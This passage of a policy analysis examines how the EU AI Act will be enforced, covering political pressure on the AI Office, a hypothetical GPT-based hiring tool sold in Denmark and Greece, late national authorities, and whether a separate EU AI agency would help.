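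Political pressure over AI enforcement could be greater than over platforms. Europe has one frontier developer of any size, Mistral, so nearly every case will target an American or Chinese company. The pressure may also take a different form, because several American companies have asked for some restraint. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea. So did Elon Musk, whose company X is trying to overturn its platform fine. But it is easier for a company to support a pause that binds all its competitors than to accept a European fine that applies only to itself.

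The same month, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen promised to bring the leading developers together to discuss pacing. The Commission would then be asking companies to cooperate voluntarily while preparing cases against some of them. That gives it a reason to delay a case even without any threat from Washington.

### A model, a chatbot and a hiring tool

Suppose a Danish firm uses OpenAI's GPT model to build a tool that sorts job applications, and sells it to employers in Denmark and Greece. Denmark has working authorities under the AI Act, and its Agency for Digital Government coordinates them. Greece had not appointed any authorities by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, which expected a draft law that month.

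| Product | AI Act, Denmark | AI Act, Greece | Data protection law | Platform law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT model | AI Office | AI Office | Irish authority leads | Does not cover the model itself |
| ChatGPT | AI Office | AI Office | Irish authority leads | Commission, with Ireland's coordinator for some ordinary duties |
| Hiring tool | Danish authorities | None as of June 2026 | Danish authority for the tool's maker, each employer's own authority for the employer | Normally does not apply |

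If the GPT model helps people write malicious software, the AI Office handles the case, and the result is the same for users in Athens and Copenhagen. The Irish data protection authority could separately examine whether OpenAI trained the model lawfully.

Several enforcers could act on a problem with ChatGPT. If its search function spread dangerous medical advice, the AI Office could ask whether OpenAI had met its duties for the underlying model. The Commission could also open a case under the Digital Services Act, because it has designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine. If the advice included false claims about a named doctor, the Irish data protection authority would have a case too. None of these cases depends on whether Greece has an AI authority. But the procedure for AI Office cases against products such as ChatGPT was still a draft in November, when the Future of Life Institute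 asked for equal procedural treatment on time limits in its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026).

The country matters for the hiring tool. Suppose it scores applicants' emotions in recorded interviews. The AI Act has banned systems that infer emotions in the workplace since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons, and the Commission's guidelines apply the ban to recruitment. An applicant in Copenhagen can complain to a Danish authority, which can fine the maker and order it to stop.

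An applicant in Athens has no Greek authority to complain to under the act. She may still benefit from a Danish case, because a company that must correct its system has to do so everywhere in the EU. She would not have this benefit if the maker were in California and sold the tool only in Greece.

Greece's data protection authority could act against the employer. The GDPR restricts decisions that a machine makes alone, but an employer can often avoid that rule by having a recruiter review the scores. Greece has also listed four fundamental rights bodies that can request documents about high-risk systems. If the documents aren't enough, the body has to ask the market surveillance authority to test the system, and Greece didn't have one.

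If OpenAI made the hiring tool itself, the AI Office would supervise it in both countries. The Greek applicant would then be better protected against OpenAI than against a small firm's product. The usual complaint about the GDPR is the opposite, that small firms faced their local authority while decisions about the largest companies took years.

### How uneven will national supervision be?

Researchers who worry about uneven enforcement of the AI Act have in mind products like the hiring tool. Their simplest evidence is that member states were late to set up enforcement. A week before the August 2025 deadline, Pinto found that 13 of the 27 states had not announced which authorities they would use, and 21 had not introduced a bill. Marcelin notes that the Commission's list of national contact points had eight entries by March 2026. Three of those were still awaiting final adoption, according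 to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*.

Poland was the slowest state to appoint its coordinator under the Digital Services Act, almost 33 months late. A state that was equally late under the AI Act would have its authority in late April 2028, nearly five months after the first high-risk rules start to apply.

The EU's regulation on products linked to deforestation is a worse precedent. States had to name authorities to enforce it by 30 December 2023, but the Commission sent formal warnings to Bulgaria, Greece, Malta and Poland only in November 2026, according to EUbusiness' *November 2026 EU infringements package* (2026). Bulgaria had named authorities for every product except rubber. The EU had twice postponed the date when companies must comply, which presumably made naming authorities seem less urgent. It has now postponed the AI Act's high-risk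 rules too, so states have the same reason to wait.

The delays should eventually end, but differences in interpretation may not. The law firm CMS counts about 2,000 market surveillance authorities that could apply the AI Act and another 208 bodies that protect fundamental rights (*There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*). Its total includes a Greek recycling agency and a regional inspectorate in Madeira. Cabas Arráiz (2026) counts only bodies with a specific role under the act and finds 72 in 30 countries, 41 of them market surveillance authorities (*Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?*).

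The higher count overstates the problem, because most of those regulators will rarely meet an AI case. The lower count may still be too high. Cabas Arráiz lists Austria, Belgium and Estonia among the countries with one main AI authority, but the Future of Life Institute had found in June that none of the three had appointed any authority. The database probably includes bodies that governments have only proposed.

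CMS also gives the main reply to these worries, which is that one regulator for all AI is impossible because nobody can supervise a bank without supervising the AI it uses. It hopes the procedure for disputed national restrictions will solve most conflicts, and thinks the Commission's guidelines make conflicts less likely. But it considers differing interpretations unavoidable in the first years.

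Data protection authorities differed widely in how they enforced the GDPR, even though they had a guarantee of complete independence and a board that could settle their disputes. The AI Act gives national AI authorities neither, so their enforcement will probably differ more, at least until the early 2030s.

This mostly concerns companies that build on frontier models and affects the frontier developers only indirectly. If a Danish authority finds that a hiring tool discriminates because of the model inside it, it can correct the tool but must leave the model to the AI Office.

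### Would a separate EU AI agency do better?

In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a negotiating position that would have made the AI Office an independent EU body with its own legal personality. Marcelin notes that the final act instead defines it as a "function" of the Commission. The Commission therefore decides on fines for AI providers, as it does for platforms, while it negotiates trade with Washington. Experts renewed the case for an independent agency in September 2026 when they called for a European digital agency.

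In response to the recent incidents, Benifei wants the existing office to get political backing, money and technical experts. The Commission sees even less need for change and said in September that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards.

The EU treaties limit how much discretion can be delegated to agencies, which would make it hard to give a new one the power to recall a model. The EU could instead follow its procedure for medicines, in which the European Medicines Agency assesses a drug and publishes its reasoning, and the Commission takes the legally binding decision. An AI agency could likewise publish its evaluation of a frontier model before the Commission decided. The Commission could still be lenient with an American company, but it would have to do so despite the agency's published findings.

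An agency would help least with the most immediate problem, the shortage of evaluators, because it would need the same few specialists. Legislators would also have to reopen an act that took three years to negotiate and that they have just amended. Money and staff for the current office would make more difference before 2028. An agency makes more sense as a longer-term answer to political pressure, if the Commission's first cases show that an agency is needed.

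### How far the comparison reaches

These predictions are based on only three platform fines, nine disputes before the European Data Protection Board, and four months of AI Office enforcement without a proceeding. The GDPR's first four months would also have been a poor guide to its later enforcement.

Compliance is also harder to judge under the AI Act than under parts of the GDPR. A regulator can check whether a company answered an access request within a month. The AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risks, and competent people disagree about how much testing is enough. Two providers can therefore be treated differently because their models differ, and outsiders may be unable to tell this from favouritism. Disputes between authorities can't arise over models, so the record is probably too pessimistic on that point. Violations will probably be harder to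 detect than the record suggests, because privacy regulators had help from the public.

The table sets out what would count for and against each prediction.

| Prediction | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier cases take as long as platform cases | First fine comes 19 months or more after the case opens | A fine within a year |
| A provider's EU address stops affecting supervision of its models | A provider moves its EU office during a case and the case continues unchanged | A move ends or delays a case |
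| Some states still lack a working authority when the high-risk rules start | At least one has none on 2 December 2027 | All 27 can investigate and fine by then |
| National authorities read the act differently for AI products | The same tool faces a ban in one country and no action in another | Authorities regularly take matching measures or investigate together |
| Courts take years to settle whether the act covers testing | No judgment two years after the first challenge | The General Court rules within a year, or providers accept the Commission's view |
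| Political pressure slows cases against American companies | A case stalls after preliminary findings while a similar one against a Chinese or European provider goes ahead | An American provider receives a fine or a market restriction on the usual timetable |
| Similar conduct by different providers meets different treatment | Cases against OpenAI and Anthropic only, with no reason given for leaving out Google and Meta | Comparable steps against all four, or published criteria |
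| Few staff limit the AI Office's own checks | Its decisions rest on documents that providers supply | It completes evaluations of several providers' models by August 2027 |

The Commission may supply the first evidence within weeks, if it opens the cases it was reportedly preparing. Detection will be harder to test, because unnoticed breaches don't appear in the statistics. The best available check would be to compare disclosures by whistleblowers, outside evaluators and affected companies with what providers had reported to the AI Office. So far that comparison includes at least one incident, at RubyGems, that the provider had not reported.
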